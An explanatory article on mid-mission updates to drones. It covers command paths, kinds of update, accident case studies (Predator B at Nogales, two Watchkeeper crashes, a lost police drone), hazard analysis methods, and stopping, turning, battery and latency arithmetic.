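# Changing a drone's mission in flight: hazards, confirmation steps and lost-link behaviour

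## What happens when an operator changes a drone's mission in flight?

A mid-mission update is any change to a drone's mode, route, goal or software that a person orders during flight. A drone, or uncrewed aircraft, commonly takes off with a mission plan in its memory, which lists waypoints (map positions that it flies to in turn), tasks and limits. A survey drone's plan might hold forty waypoints, an instruction to take a photograph at each one and a maximum height. The aircraft can follow the plan by itself while the operator watches from the ground or another aircraft and steps in when the plan no longer fits the situation.

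A drone's mission may need to change in flight for ordinary reasons. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) describes a system for giving drones new missions in the air and tests it on several such cases. In one simulation, a mapping drone was draining its battery faster than predicted, so the user cut the mapping area by half. In another, someone watching video from a fire-lookout drone wanted a closer look at a place where a fire might have started. The crew could always land the drone, reprogram it and send it back out, but that takes time and uses battery power.

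### From the screen to the motors

Suppose the operator drags one waypoint 200 metres east and sends the change. Several pieces of equipment have to handle that order before the drone responds, and they hold very different information about the flight.

The operator enters the order at the ground control station, the computer and controls used to monitor and command the aircraft. The station can be a laptop running software such as QGroundControl, which handles flight control and mission planning on desktop and mobile devices. QGroundControl comes from Dronecode, the open-source project behind the PX4 drone autopilot. The station holds the mission plan and whatever the operator has typed or drawn. Its map shows the aircraft's position only as of the last status message received.

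The order then crosses the command link, the radio or satellite connection that carries orders up to the aircraft and status messages, called telemetry, back down. Unless someone has programmed the route in advance, the operator needs this connection to control the flight at all, according to the US Federal Communications Commission text in sUAS News' *FCC Starts Rulemaking on Licensed Spectrum for Unmanned Aircraft Use* (2023). At that time the United States had licensed no spectrum exclusively for drone communications. Operators generally used unlicensed or experimental frequencies, which gave them no right to protection from harmful interference. The link's capacity can also be limited. Meier, in a slide overview of PX4, describes MAVLink, a message format common on small drones, as a low-bandwidth protocol with only eight bytes of overhead.

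On many drones the order next reaches a mission computer, or companion computer. According to PX4's *Companion Computers*, it does the heavy computation required by features such as collision prevention, and it usually relays traffic from the ground. Simpler drones don't have one, and in the basic layout in PX4's system overview the telemetry radio connects directly to the autopilot. Zudaire and colleagues mounted a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, on a small quadcopter and ran the mission software on it. They also kept a separate connection from the ground to the autopilot so that a person could take over if necessary. The mission computer holds the mission logic and can process camera images, but it relies on the autopilot for data about the aircraft's motion.

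The autopilot, or flight controller, turns the mission into movement. PX4's architectural overview describes this in stages. An estimator uses sensor readings to calculate the aircraft's likely state, including its position and its attitude (how it is tilted and which way it points). A controller compares that estimate with a setpoint, or target value, and computes a correction. With the waypoint now further east, the position controller outputs a tilt and a thrust that will carry the drone east. A mixer then translates the required forces into a command for each motor, while keeping within limits. The electronic speed controllers that drive the motors receive only these commands, with no information about waypoints.

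PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show the controllers as a cascade, with position control as the outer loop around faster loops that govern tilt and rotation. Cummings and Mitchell, who analyse how one person can control several drones, extend this cascade with an outermost loop for managing the mission and its payload, such as a camera. They also include a continual check of the system's health that runs alongside all the loops. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it, so a drone that cannot hold its height cannot carry out an order to search a hillside.

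The age of the information varies just as much. Most of PX4's motion-sensor drivers take 1,000 samples a second and publish the combined result 250 times a second, or once every 4 milliseconds. Meier's slides put attitude control on the autopilot at more than 250 cycles a second with under a millisecond of delay. The navigator, the part of PX4 that handles autonomous flight along a route, runs considerably slower because it has no need of such speed. The operator's picture is older than any of these, and it goes on ageing while the operator thinks. When an order reaches the aircraft, the picture behind it has an age of

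*time for status to come down + time to decide + time for the order to go up.*

If the signal takes half a second each way and the operator thinks for ten seconds, the order is based on a picture that is 11 seconds old when it reaches the drone. A drone flying at 15 metres a second has moved 165 metres in that time. These numbers are illustrative, but Zudaire and colleagues meet the same problem in a package-delivery example, where they mark the drone's position as unknown because it keeps moving while the user writes the new requirements.

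Data about other aircraft also goes out of date. In *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026) propose a maximum age for data on neighbouring drones. Their software blocks a manoeuvre if the latest data is older than that.

So the operator, who knows the purpose of the flight, sees the oldest data, while the electronics nearest the motors have the newest data but no information about that purpose. In Zudaire and colleagues' design, the vehicle and its onboard computer can fly a mission without a ground computer. This helps when the link fails and the aircraft has to fall back on stored behaviour, but it also means that the aircraft keeps following the old plan while the operator is preparing the new one.

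### Four kinds of update

**A change of mode** selects a behaviour that the aircraft already has on board. "Hold" makes a multirotor stop and hover, and "return home" sends an aircraft back to its launch point. The order can be tiny because it only has to name the mode, but it can change how the autopilot controls the aircraft. PX4's multirotor controller runs its position loop only when the aircraft is holding position or when the requested speed along some axis is zero, so an order to hold can activate a loop that the autopilot was bypassing. The result may also depend on stored data that has changed since take-off. Nelson and colleagues give their drone a mode that returns it to an "anchor", a recorded position that the drone updates with each new command, so the same order given twice in one flight can send it to two different places.

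**An edit to the route** changes the data in the mission plan but not the mission's purpose. The operator moves, adds or deletes waypoints. The edited version is a draft plan, and the aircraft keeps flying the active plan until the change takes effect. In February 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter edited an MQ-20 drone's route from the cockpit. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) relays a statement from the manufacturer, General Atomics, that the pilot moved the drone's waypoints and also ordered it to fly combat patrols. Ordering a patrol goes beyond a route edit.

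**A new goal** tells the aircraft what to achieve and leaves software to work out the movements. In October 2026 another F-22 pilot gave what the US Air Force called high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, a jet-powered drone that Anduril builds to accompany crewed fighters. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the drone's onboard software interpreted the directives and carried them out in real time, through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. An operator who moves a waypoint can compare the line on the map with the path the aircraft takes, but software that interprets a goal can choose a course of action the operator did not have in mind. Stassis's account comes from an Air Force announcement and quotes none of the directives, so readers cannot judge how much interpreting the software had to do.

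**New software loaded in flight** changes what the aircraft can do. GA-ASI (2023), the aircraft-making arm of General Atomics, claims to have done this on April 6, 2023 with an MQ-20 controlled by "AI pilots", programs trained to fly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score). The aircraft sent data on the programs' performance to the ground, engineers retrained them, and a satellite link carried the new versions back up within minutes. The company does not explain in its press release how anyone checked the retrained programs before they took control.

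Loading new software is different from switching between programs that are already installed. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* describes a flight in which a YFQ-44A ran one company's mission software and then another's, both on board from the start. For the command link, such a switch is closer to a change of mode because the link doesn't have to carry new code, though the aircraft's behaviour may change a great deal.

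### Commanding each action, or supervising

How much work an update requires of the operator depends on what they were doing just before it. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*, on an earlier F-22 test in November 2025, gives the usual distinction that a human "in the loop" approves every action, while a human "on the loop" supervises and intervenes when necessary. These terms are used loosely. People also say "pilot in the loop" for someone who steers the aircraft directly with a stick, which is much more hands-on than approving what software proposes.

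Supervision appeals to air forces because, as in the F-22 tests, the pilot of a single-seat fighter is already flying one aircraft and cannot steer another. Long flights are another reason to supervise a drone rather than steer it. Taylor, in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, reports General Atomics' account of a test flight of more than four hours in which a person switched on a drone's autonomy from a ground console and then sent it mission-level commands. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the limits on how many drones one person can handle to the nested loops, because an operator who has to manage the inner loops has less attention left for the mission.

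Supervision may soon be the legal norm for a large class of US civil drones. The Federal Aviation Administration's proposed Part 108 would govern routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. "Flight coordinators" would issue high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling the aircraft directly, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Industry groups and numerous operators objected that this effectively rules out traditional piloting. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final version had been under regulatory review since July 10, and the agency must issue it by December 7, 2026.

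Nelson and colleagues note, however, that operators who normally supervise a drone sometimes engage more directly, by voice, gesture or screen, because they know something its software cannot reliably work out, such as that a medical package needs to go to a slightly different spot. A mid-mission update like this is difficult because someone who has been watching must now give a precise order based on a picture that may be several seconds old. Nelson and colleagues list limited visibility, lost spatial awareness, distraction and recklessness as reasons such orders go wrong. A drone that obeys a bad order can hit the ground, a bystander or another drone. A supervisor gives fewer orders than a pilot, but each one sets off more activity on board, and there may be less chance to correct it partway through.

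### From patrol to search

Zudaire and colleagues open their paper with a case that involves nearly everything above. A drone is patrolling between set points at high altitude. It sends video of the ground to a control centre at low resolution because the link has little capacity. Then a report comes in that a person wearing a red jacket has gone missing near the patrol area.

The staff decide to use the drone already there. They want it to search the area systematically from low altitude, check high-resolution photographs for red, and land if it finds something. At this point only the people in the control centre know about the jacket. The drone has no stored behaviour called "look for red", so somebody has to turn this information into flight limits, camera settings and code.

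| | On patrol | For the search |
|---|---|---|
| Height | High | Low |
| Path | Between patrol points, repeatedly | Systematic coverage of the area |
| Camera mode | Low-resolution video | High-resolution photographs |
| Camera direction | Set for the patrol | Straight down |
| Image processing on board | No red detection | A new module that detects red |
| What a detection leads to | Staff watch the video and decide | The drone lands |

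The order therefore gives the drone a new goal, a new route and new software at once. Zudaire and colleagues flew a simpler version of this scenario with a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a simple quadcopter, over a patrol area divided into 48 locations. The drone dropped to a lower height and revisited the same locations, with the new module checking for red objects at each one. The flight tested the change from one mission to another, and it provides little evidence of whether the drone would find a missing person on a real hillside.

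The changes in the table also constrain one another. The drone's software must not connect the new module while the camera is in use, and the camera must point downwards before the search begins. Engineers call rules like these transition requirements. They limit what the aircraft may do during the changeover, the period after it stops following the old mission's rules and before it starts following the new ones. For the patrol drone, that period includes the whole descent, when it has stopped patrolling and is still too high to search but must still fly safely.

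## What has gone wrong when people changed a drone's instructions in flight?

Transition requirements, like the rule that the patrol drone's camera must point down before the search starts, exist because equipment set up for one task can do harm when another begins. In 2006 a US border-patrol drone crashed after a lever set for its camera began to control its fuel valve. Two British Army drones later dived into runways after their crews had switched off protections in the landing software. A British police drone drifted away when its pilot told it to return to a place it had never recorded. Some of these people weren't trying to change the mission; the border-patrol pilot, for example, only wanted to switch consoles. But in each case someone gave a flying aircraft an order that had an effect they did not expect.

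### The fuel lever at Nogales

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B, a large turboprop drone with a 66-foot wingspan, was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). A pilot from the drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground control station in Sierra Vista, Arizona. He used one of the station's two nearly identical consoles, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, he could transfer control of the aircraft to the camera console.

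Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP from the National Transportation Safety Board, gives the functions:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris wider |
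| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the wind) | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators normally left the lever in the middle.

The pilot began a shift at 3 a.m. Soon afterwards a screen on his console went blank, then came back with its data frozen. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces parts of the NTSB's factual report, he then told the agent that he needed the other seat and checked the ignition and stability settings there. At some point he phoned his former instructor, who was in a building across the ramp. The checklist required him to match the levers on the two consoles, with a second person helping, before transferring control. He later told investigators that he was in a hurry and neither matched the levers nor had a second person help.

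The pilot intended to continue the same flight from a working console. When he transferred control, the lever's middle position became a command to close the fuel valve, and the engine stopped.

The second console made this hard to see. Its main display normally left out engine data because camera operators do not use it, and the pilot recalled seeing none after the switch. Another screen showed engine warnings, but mixed them with several other warnings in no order of urgency. An alarm sounded, but the tone was the same for every fault, and a technician thought it meant that a satellite connection had dropped. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why.

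With the engine off, the aircraft ran on its battery and shut down equipment to save power, including its satellite communications and its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control. The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen too, though it had not. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

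Instead, the pilot shut down the ground equipment that carried the command link to trigger the lost-link procedure, the stored behaviour that an aircraft follows when the link fails. The procedure called for a climb to 15,000 feet and a set course until someone restored contact. This might have been a reasonable response to two frozen consoles, but the engine had stopped and the aircraft could not climb. It glided along the stored route until it was too low for the ground antenna to reach it. Werfelman (2007) reports in *Reining in the UAs* that the instructor arrived soon after the pilot had cut the link and noticed that the levers were wrong, but by then he could not re-establish control. Nothing on board could automatically reopen the fuel valve and restart the engine. The drone crashed within 100 yards of a house, without injuring anyone.

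Air traffic controllers expected the drone to be at 15,000 feet, on the course it had followed after earlier link failures. But it had descended below its reserved airspace of 14,000 to 16,000 feet, and without a transponder they could not see its altitude. A controller closed the airspace from the ground up to 15,000 feet, but neither he nor the pilot declared an emergency.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station. CBP had allowed him to fly only with an instructor physically present. He had 27 hours on the Predator B and 519 on the older Predator A, whose console has no condition lever. The Board also blamed poor maintenance and supervision. Consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on this flight, and staff had got used to restarting them. To get the aircraft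 flying that day, a technician had swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles, which may have moved the fault to the backup console.

The danger posed by the lever was already known, or should have been. In July 2004 the engine of a very similar drone operated by the US Coast Guard stopped in the same way after its crew switched positions, although that crew managed to restart it. The design had led to two engine stoppages in under two years, so better checklist discipline was unlikely to be enough to fix the problem.

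The NTSB's recommendations reflect this. It made 22, of which 17 went to CBP and five to the Federal Aviation Administration, as the NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) lists them. The first asked CBP to have General Atomics modify the system so that the engine could not shut down inadvertently. Others called for:

- distinct warnings for critical faults, in order of urgency;
- a way to restart the engine during a lost-link flight without line-of-sight control;
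- lost-link routes that keep risk to people low and end, if contact never returns, in a safe zone for a crash landing;
- a transponder that keeps working when the engine stops;
- a backup pilot, or someone equally capable, readily available during flights.

After the crash, someone proposed a change that would block a transfer of control while the levers were in different positions. This would be a runtime check, which tests during flight whether the system can carry out an order safely. It would serve the same purpose as the checklist, even when the pilot was in a hurry. The NTSB could not judge whether the change worked because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details it requested.

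Changing where a drone is going can also make its stored lost-link settings wrong. The investigators found that one pilot had entered a lost-link altitude at the start of a mission and did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. If the link had failed there, the drone could have descended below its approved airspace.

### Two Watchkeepers that "landed" in the air

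Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone that lands automatically. The crew sends commands, and an onboard computer moves the control surfaces. During an approach, the computer abandons the landing if certain measurements go outside their limits or equipment fails, then flies the aircraft back up for another attempt.

Crews can switch off many of these automatic aborts individually, using overrides meant for landings in poor conditions or with failed equipment. They can also select "master override", which disables every automatic abort and leaves only the crew's own abort command. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), master override is for cases where flying another circuit might increase the risk to life.

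Both crashes turned on how the software decides that the aircraft has landed. An earlier prototype had a physical switch on its main landing gear. The manufacturer, Thales, chose a software test instead, partly because such switches had failed on a related drone and rough landing strips could damage them. The test looks for the movement of a touchdown:

*change in acceleration − pitch rate > 7, for 0.1 seconds.*

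The software subtracts the pitch rate, which is how fast the nose rises or drops in degrees per second, from the acceleration in metres per second squared. It compares the result with 7, despite the mixed units. In a real landing, the impact of the main wheels raises the acceleration. The nose then drops, which makes the pitch rate negative, so subtracting it raises the result further.

A sharp enough nose-down movement in the air can also pass this test. For example, an acceleration term of −4 and a pitch rate of −12 give a result of 8. To prevent false landings, the software normally applies the test only when the laser altimeters measure a height of less than 1 metre, a period the inquiry calls the "ground touch window". Once the software has registered a landing and the aircraft reaches the final stage of its approach, the tail surfaces push the nose down to press the nose wheel onto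 the runway.

The Watchkeeper drone WK031 crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014 while a civilian crew from UAV Tactical Systems was flying it (Shephard Media, *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*). According to FlightGlobal's account of the inquiry, the crew feared that a wet runway would interfere with the laser altimeters and make the software abandon the landing. To make sure the aircraft landed, they selected an override for differences in altitude readings, and then master override.

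Master override also meant that if the software detected a fault or disagreement in the laser altimeters late in the approach, it stopped using them and opened the ground touch window at 20 metres instead of 1. The designers had widened the window to allow for errors in GPS height. The software registered a touchdown in turbulent air while WK031 was still 10 to 15 feet (roughly 3 to 4.5 metres) up. The normal 1-metre window would still have been closed at that height. The aircraft pitched down into the ground, while the control station indicated that it had landed. The crew learned of the accident from a "crash" call on the airport's radio frequency.

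The inquiry said the computer worked "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, head of the Defence Safety Authority, called the logic "not fit for purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*.

**WK006** crashed at Boscombe Down on 2 November 2015, a year after WK031. Low cloud covered the airfield, and the ground radar used for landings was out of order, so the aircraft had to land by GPS. The crew expected the cloud to cause false warnings that the aircraft was too near the ground. Following their reference cards, they used the "altitude deviation" override to stop those warnings from automatically aborting the landing. The software had swapped this override with the one labelled "ground proximity", which was a known problem.

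The laser altimeters come on at the connect point, where the landing phase starts. The aircraft was around 110 metres up, above their effective range. Their beams bounced off cloud just below it, and they measured a height of less than a metre on all three approaches.

| Approach | False reading under 1 metre? | False touchdown registered? | Timeout abort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 15:38 | Yes | No | On | Automatic abort |
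| Second, 15:42 | Yes | Yes | On | Automatic abort |
| Third, 15:49 | Yes | Yes | Off, because of master override | Crash |

The timeout in the table abandons a landing if the aircraft does not reach the rolling stage within 2.8 seconds of the first low readings. It has no override of its own, so only master override can disable it. It ended the approach twice, and the crew saw the message "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT".

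After the first abort, the crew ordered "land" again, intending the aircraft to rejoin the approach. Instead, it turned towards the first waypoint of the landing route, and they had to abort manually. After the second abort, they discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight, then selected master override so that the aircraft would complete the landing.

On the third approach, the software falsely registered a touchdown, then a bounce, then a landing, all within four seconds and while the aircraft was more than 300 feet above the ground. The aircraft kept descending normally for nearly a minute, until it was about 7 metres above the runway and the software went straight to its post-landing actions. The tail surfaces pushed the nose down, and the aircraft hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees.

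The crew's screens briefly showed "air jump", the software's term for a bounce after touchdown, and then the timeout message again. A bounce at 300 feet is impossible, so the message was strong evidence that the software had the aircraft's state wrong. But the crew would have needed to understand the landing logic in detail to recognise this in time.

They also had other options. The aircraft had taken off with about 14 hours of fuel and had been flying for less than five. The captain described feeling pressure to land, and it would soon be dark, but the recordings contain no discussion of waiting for a break in the cloud. The Defence Safety Authority's panel (2016) found that having an official low-cloud procedure had made such a landing seem normal. It also criticised the unit's flying supervision. The supervisor was not qualified on Watchkeeper and relied on others to decide whether to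 launch.

The panel identified the cloud, the use of the laser readings at the connect point and the faulty software logic as causes. The computer had GPS and barometric measurements of the drone's height, and comparing either with the laser readings would have exposed the error. The panel recommended changing the software so that it could not declare a touchdown or start its post-landing actions in the air.

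In both accidents the crews used master override because they saw aborts as obstacles to landing. WK031's crew did so before any abort had occurred, whereas WK006's had already seen the protection work twice. The military issued safety advice about WK031 in February 2015, but it did not publish the full *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) until nine months after the second crash. Garwood then concluded that Watchkeeper should no longer count as an "all-weather" aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’*.

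### The police drone with no home

Small drones with much simpler software can fail in a similar way. DroneDJ's *UK investigation reveals how police operator ‘lost’ a $7K Parrot drone* describes the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's investigation into a Parrot Anafi USA that Thames Valley Police were using for a night search over an Oxfordshire quarry.

The pilot took off 37 seconds after switching the drone on. The drone had no GPS signal at take-off or at any point in the flight, so it could not record its take-off position. When it was about 120 metres away, the pilot noticed mist and found the drone's light harder to see. Unsure which way it was facing, he pressed "return to home", expecting it to fly back to him.

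The drone had no home position to fly to and drifted north in the wind while the pilot tried the function again. According to the log, the pilot selected it five times, first at 3 minutes 53 seconds into the flight, and the connection failed exactly two minutes later. The drone turned up undamaged the next day in a playground more than three miles away.

The drone could still respond to manual controls, but the log contains no manual input after the pilot first tried to send it home. He had only 3.5 hours of flying experience, 90 minutes of it in the previous 90 days. Flying manually is difficult without knowing which way a drone is facing, although he did see it again as it drifted away. Parrot maintained that its app would have displayed a "No GPS signal" alert. Even if the pilot saw this alert, he had to work out that the return function would not work without GPS.

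The police force gave him extensive retraining and changed its checklist. Pilots must now confirm that the drone has recorded its home point and, if they have time, test the return function. They can do this near the take-off point, where a failure is much easier to deal with than over a misty quarry.

### Four hazards to look for

British military investigators divide an accident sequence into a cause, a hazard and the accident itself. The hazard is the state in which harm has become possible. For WK006, this state lasted almost a minute, while the aircraft was flying with its software set to "on ground". Designers want to prevent such states, or at least make them obvious while someone can still act.

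| Hazard | How an order leads to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mode | A control or command has a different effect in the system's current state | The Predator's lever; WK006 turning back to the first waypoint after a second "land" order |
| An override that removes a protection | The operator disables an alarm believed to be false, and loses protection against a real fault | Master override on both Watchkeepers |
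| An impossible order | The aircraft lacks the data, power or performance to carry it out | Returning home without a home position; climbing without an engine |
| Conflict with terrain or traffic | The aircraft can follow the order, but the ground or another aircraft is in the way | A lost-link altitude that is too low for a new area |

One hazard can lead to another. At Nogales, a lever in the wrong mode stopped the engine, so the aircraft could not make its lost-link climb. It then descended into airspace where it could have encountered other aircraft.

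The same hazards occur elsewhere in aviation. In 1995, an airliner's crew near Cali, Colombia, selected the wrong radio beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Lost-link behaviour can also cause an airspace conflict, as when a US Navy Fire Scout drone strayed into restricted airspace near Washington in 2010. An incomplete upload can leave a drone with only part of a new plan, which may be impossible to follow or lead somewhere dangerous.

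These accidents show how mid-mission updates can go wrong, but not how often they do. Calculating a rate would require a count of all updates, including the many that cause no trouble. The nine console lockups before Nogales do not provide that count because they were equipment faults, not transfers between consoles. Investigators also tend to examine crashes and lost aircraft, so a wrong order that a pilot quickly corrects may never appear in a public record.

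### Finding the hazards before a flight

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for dangerous situations before they happen. *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems* (Vierhauser, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies it to people supervising small drones. Analysts have to consider the operator, the display and the aircraft together, because the Predator's lever and the Watchkeeper's altimeters could each work perfectly and still be dangerous in combination with the rest of the system.

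One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a crash or a collision. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, marking which orders go to each component and what information comes back. For every order, they ask how it could be unsafe. Applied to the transfer between the Predator's consoles, the questions look like this:

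1. **What if nobody gives the order?** The pilot might remain at a frozen console, unable to control the aircraft.
2. **What if someone gives it in the wrong conditions?** If the levers don't match, the transfer could stop the engine.
3. **What if it comes too early, too late or out of sequence?** The pilot might transfer control before moving the lever or before anyone is there to help.
4. **What if its effect stops too soon or lasts too long?** This question matters more for an order that stays in force, such as an override that a crew selects for one approach and leaves on for the next.

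The analysts then investigate how each unsafe order could arise. For the mismatched levers, they would find that camera operators leave theirs in the middle, that the second console does not show engine data and that every alarm sounds alike. From this they could write requirements to block transfers until the levers match and to give engine failure a distinct alarm, then test both in a simulator.

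A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an accident back to the combinations of events that could produce it. A simplified branch for WK006 would be:

*nose-down command in the air = false low reading AND touchdown-like movement AND timeout abort disabled.*

This branch leads to a crash only if all three conditions hold. On the second approach the first two held, but the timeout still prevented a crash. A designer who drew this branch could see that master override removed the last barrier, and could add a comparison with GPS height to prevent the first condition.

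CBP told the NTSB that it had not used a system safety process, meaning an organised way of identifying and controlling hazards. It also had not required General Atomics to carry out a comprehensive safety assessment of the Predator B. Such an assessment could have examined the lever problem, which had already occurred in the 2004 Coast Guard incident.

Even a careful analysis can miss things, because complicated systems have too many combinations to examine one by one. Watchkeeper's list of abort conditions includes 11 individual overrides. If each could be on or off independently, there would be 2,048 possible settings before counting the master override, weather or equipment faults. Analysts also need to know how people use the equipment. They could learn from the Predator's manual what the middle lever position did, but they might have to watch a camera operator at work to learn that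 the lever was usually in that position.

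## Why can a drone not switch to a new goal at once?

The Watchkeeper and Predator crews gave orders that had unexpected effects. But even an order that everyone understands and the aircraft can follow takes time to carry out. A flying drone has to slow down or turn, keep enough battery to get home, and deal with any half-finished task. The operator also chose the order using a picture that was already out of date.

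### Stopping and turning

A quadcopter brakes by tilting backwards, so that part of its thrust pushes against its direction of travel. If it slows down at a steady rate, then

*stopping distance = v² / 2a,*

where v is the speed and a is the rate of braking. As an illustration, a quadcopter that flies at 15 metres a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres and five seconds to stop. Each second of delay before it starts braking adds another 15 metres. Because the formula squares the speed, the same drone at half the speed would stop in under 10 metres.

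Regulators use this arithmetic to decide how much room a drone needs around its planned route. It appears in FOCA's *How to apply for an operational authorization based on SORA*, guidance from the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation on a standard method of assessing the risk of a drone flight. There the braking rate depends on the drone's tilt:

*a = g × tan(tilt angle),*

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Braking at 3 metres per second squared therefore takes a tilt of about 17 degrees. At 45 degrees, the steepest tilt for which FOCA offers the formula, the drone in the illustration would stop in 11.5 metres. But FOCA also assumes motors that can produce at least twice the aircraft's weight in thrust, and a drone with a heavy parcel may not have that much to spare.

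In FOCA's worked example, a multirotor flying at 10 metres a second needs a margin of 22.1 metres. Braking takes up only 5.1 metres of this. The drone covers another 10 metres during the pilot's one-second reaction time, and the remaining 7 metres allow for errors in the map and in the drone's position.

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, so it turns instead of stopping. Its turn radius is

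*v² / (g × tan(bank angle)).*

An aircraft flying at 30 metres a second in a 30-degree bank has a turning radius of about 159 metres. FOCA uses the same example and gets a full margin of 195.9 metres after adding the reaction time and position errors. Operators who don't want to do the calculation can instead use FOCA's rule of thumb of ten seconds' flight at cruising speed, which would be 300 metres for this aircraft.

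To reverse course, the same aircraft flies a half circle about 500 metres long, which takes nearly 17 seconds and leaves it 318 metres to one side of its old track. A wind of 5 metres a second would also blow it about 83 metres during the turn. Some nearby points are hard to reach too. For example, a new waypoint 100 metres directly to the left lies inside the tightest circle the aircraft can fly, so it has to fly away and come back.

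Height changes need room as well. FOCA estimates that a climbing fixed-wing aircraft gains another 0.3v²/g before it levels off, which is 27.5 metres at 30 metres a second. (FOCA's own example gives 3.06 metres, apparently because someone used a speed of 10 metres a second for that line.)

A line on a map does not show how tightly a drone can turn. In *Robust Energy-Aware Routing for Air-Ground Cooperative Multi-UAV Delivery in Wind-Uncertain Environments*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated delivery drones that fly from a truck and return to it. Their software normally rounds off the corners of a route to suit the aircraft's turning circle. When they removed that step, the sharpest turn rose from about 11 degrees to about 105.

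### Enough battery to come back

Suppose a drone is 4 kilometres from home with 900 seconds of battery left, and it must keep 180 of those seconds in reserve. It flies through the air at 15 metres a second, and a wind of 5 metres a second is blowing away from home, so it covers 20 metres a second over the ground on the way out and 10 on the way back. The operator sends it 2 kilometres further out.

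The drone takes 100 seconds to get there. It will then be 6 kilometres from home and need 600 seconds to return. The time it can spend on the task is

*900 − 180 − 100 − 600 = 20 seconds.*

Before the order, the drone needed 400 seconds to get home and had 320 to spare. Each extra kilometre adds 50 seconds on the way out and 100 on the way back, so flying two kilometres farther uses 300 of the spare seconds. An operator who looked only at the outbound trip would see a flight of less than two minutes and 15 minutes of battery.

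The result is also very sensitive to wind. If the wind rises by 1 metre a second, the drone arrives slightly sooner, in 95 seconds, but takes 667 seconds to return. The round trip alone would then use 42 seconds of its reserve, instead of leaving 20 seconds for the task.

Counting the battery in seconds works only if the drone draws roughly constant power. Li and colleagues make a similar simplification in their model, where an aircraft in level flight at constant airspeed draws constant power and climbing adds to it. They also calculate energy use separately for an empty drone and one carrying 8 kilograms.

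A drone can have too little energy left to get back safely long before its battery is empty. *Energy-Aware Wind-Resilient Routing for Truck-Assisted Multi-UAV Delivery under Wind Uncertainty* (2026) counts this as a "return failure". A safe abort has to come before that point, which the drone in the illustration could pass while flying normally towards its new goal.

Li and colleagues tested software that estimates the wind during flight and rules out any leg that would leave the drone too little energy for a cautious return. In simulations, 92.4% of missions succeeded and 3.5% failed with this check, compared with 74.6% and 19.1% without it. In a separate set of runs, a simpler program that always chose the next leg that needed the least energy failed about 70% of the time, even with a full energy budget.

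The check cannot make up for a lack of energy, however. When Li and colleagues halved the energy budget in those runs, their software's success rate fell from 95.6% to 66.2%. It still had no failures, but it abandoned 30.2% of missions, up from 2.6%. A drone that receives a new goal late in its flight is in a similar position, and rejecting the goal will often be correct. These were all simulations with wind sorted into a few classes, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular drone, but the drop without the check is large enough to take seriously.

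### Orders that arrive late

In the earlier example, an order reaches the drone 11 seconds after the moment shown on the operator's screen. A drone flying at 15 metres a second moves 165 metres in that time. If the order is to stop, the drone needs another 37.5 metres to brake, so it comes to rest 202.5 metres beyond the position the screen showed when the operator started thinking. If a forbidden zone began 200 metres ahead of that position, the drone would stop 2.5 metres inside it.

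The battery figures also go out of date. Suppose the operator in the energy example correctly calculates that the drone will have 20 seconds for its new task. If the drone circles over its old survey area for the 11 seconds before the order arrives, it has only 9 seconds left for the task. If it instead spends those 11 seconds flying home under the old plan, it also moves 110 metres further from the new goal, and only 3.5 seconds remain. Correct sums can therefore be out of date when the order arrives, which is one reason for the aircraft to check the order again at that point.

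A ground control station can correct for some of this. It holds the active plan, so it could estimate and show where the drone will probably be when the order arrives. This works less well for things outside the plan, such as a gust of wind or a person walking into a landing area.

Running software close to the aircraft avoids most of the delay. *AeroDaaS* (Astu, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for writing drone applications that can respond to what the camera sees. In tests with a real drone, the median time from receiving an image to sending a movement command was 73 milliseconds. At 15 metres a second, a drone covers about a metre in that time. But the software only had to keep a person in a hazard vest in view, which is much easier than deciding whether to abandon a delivery.

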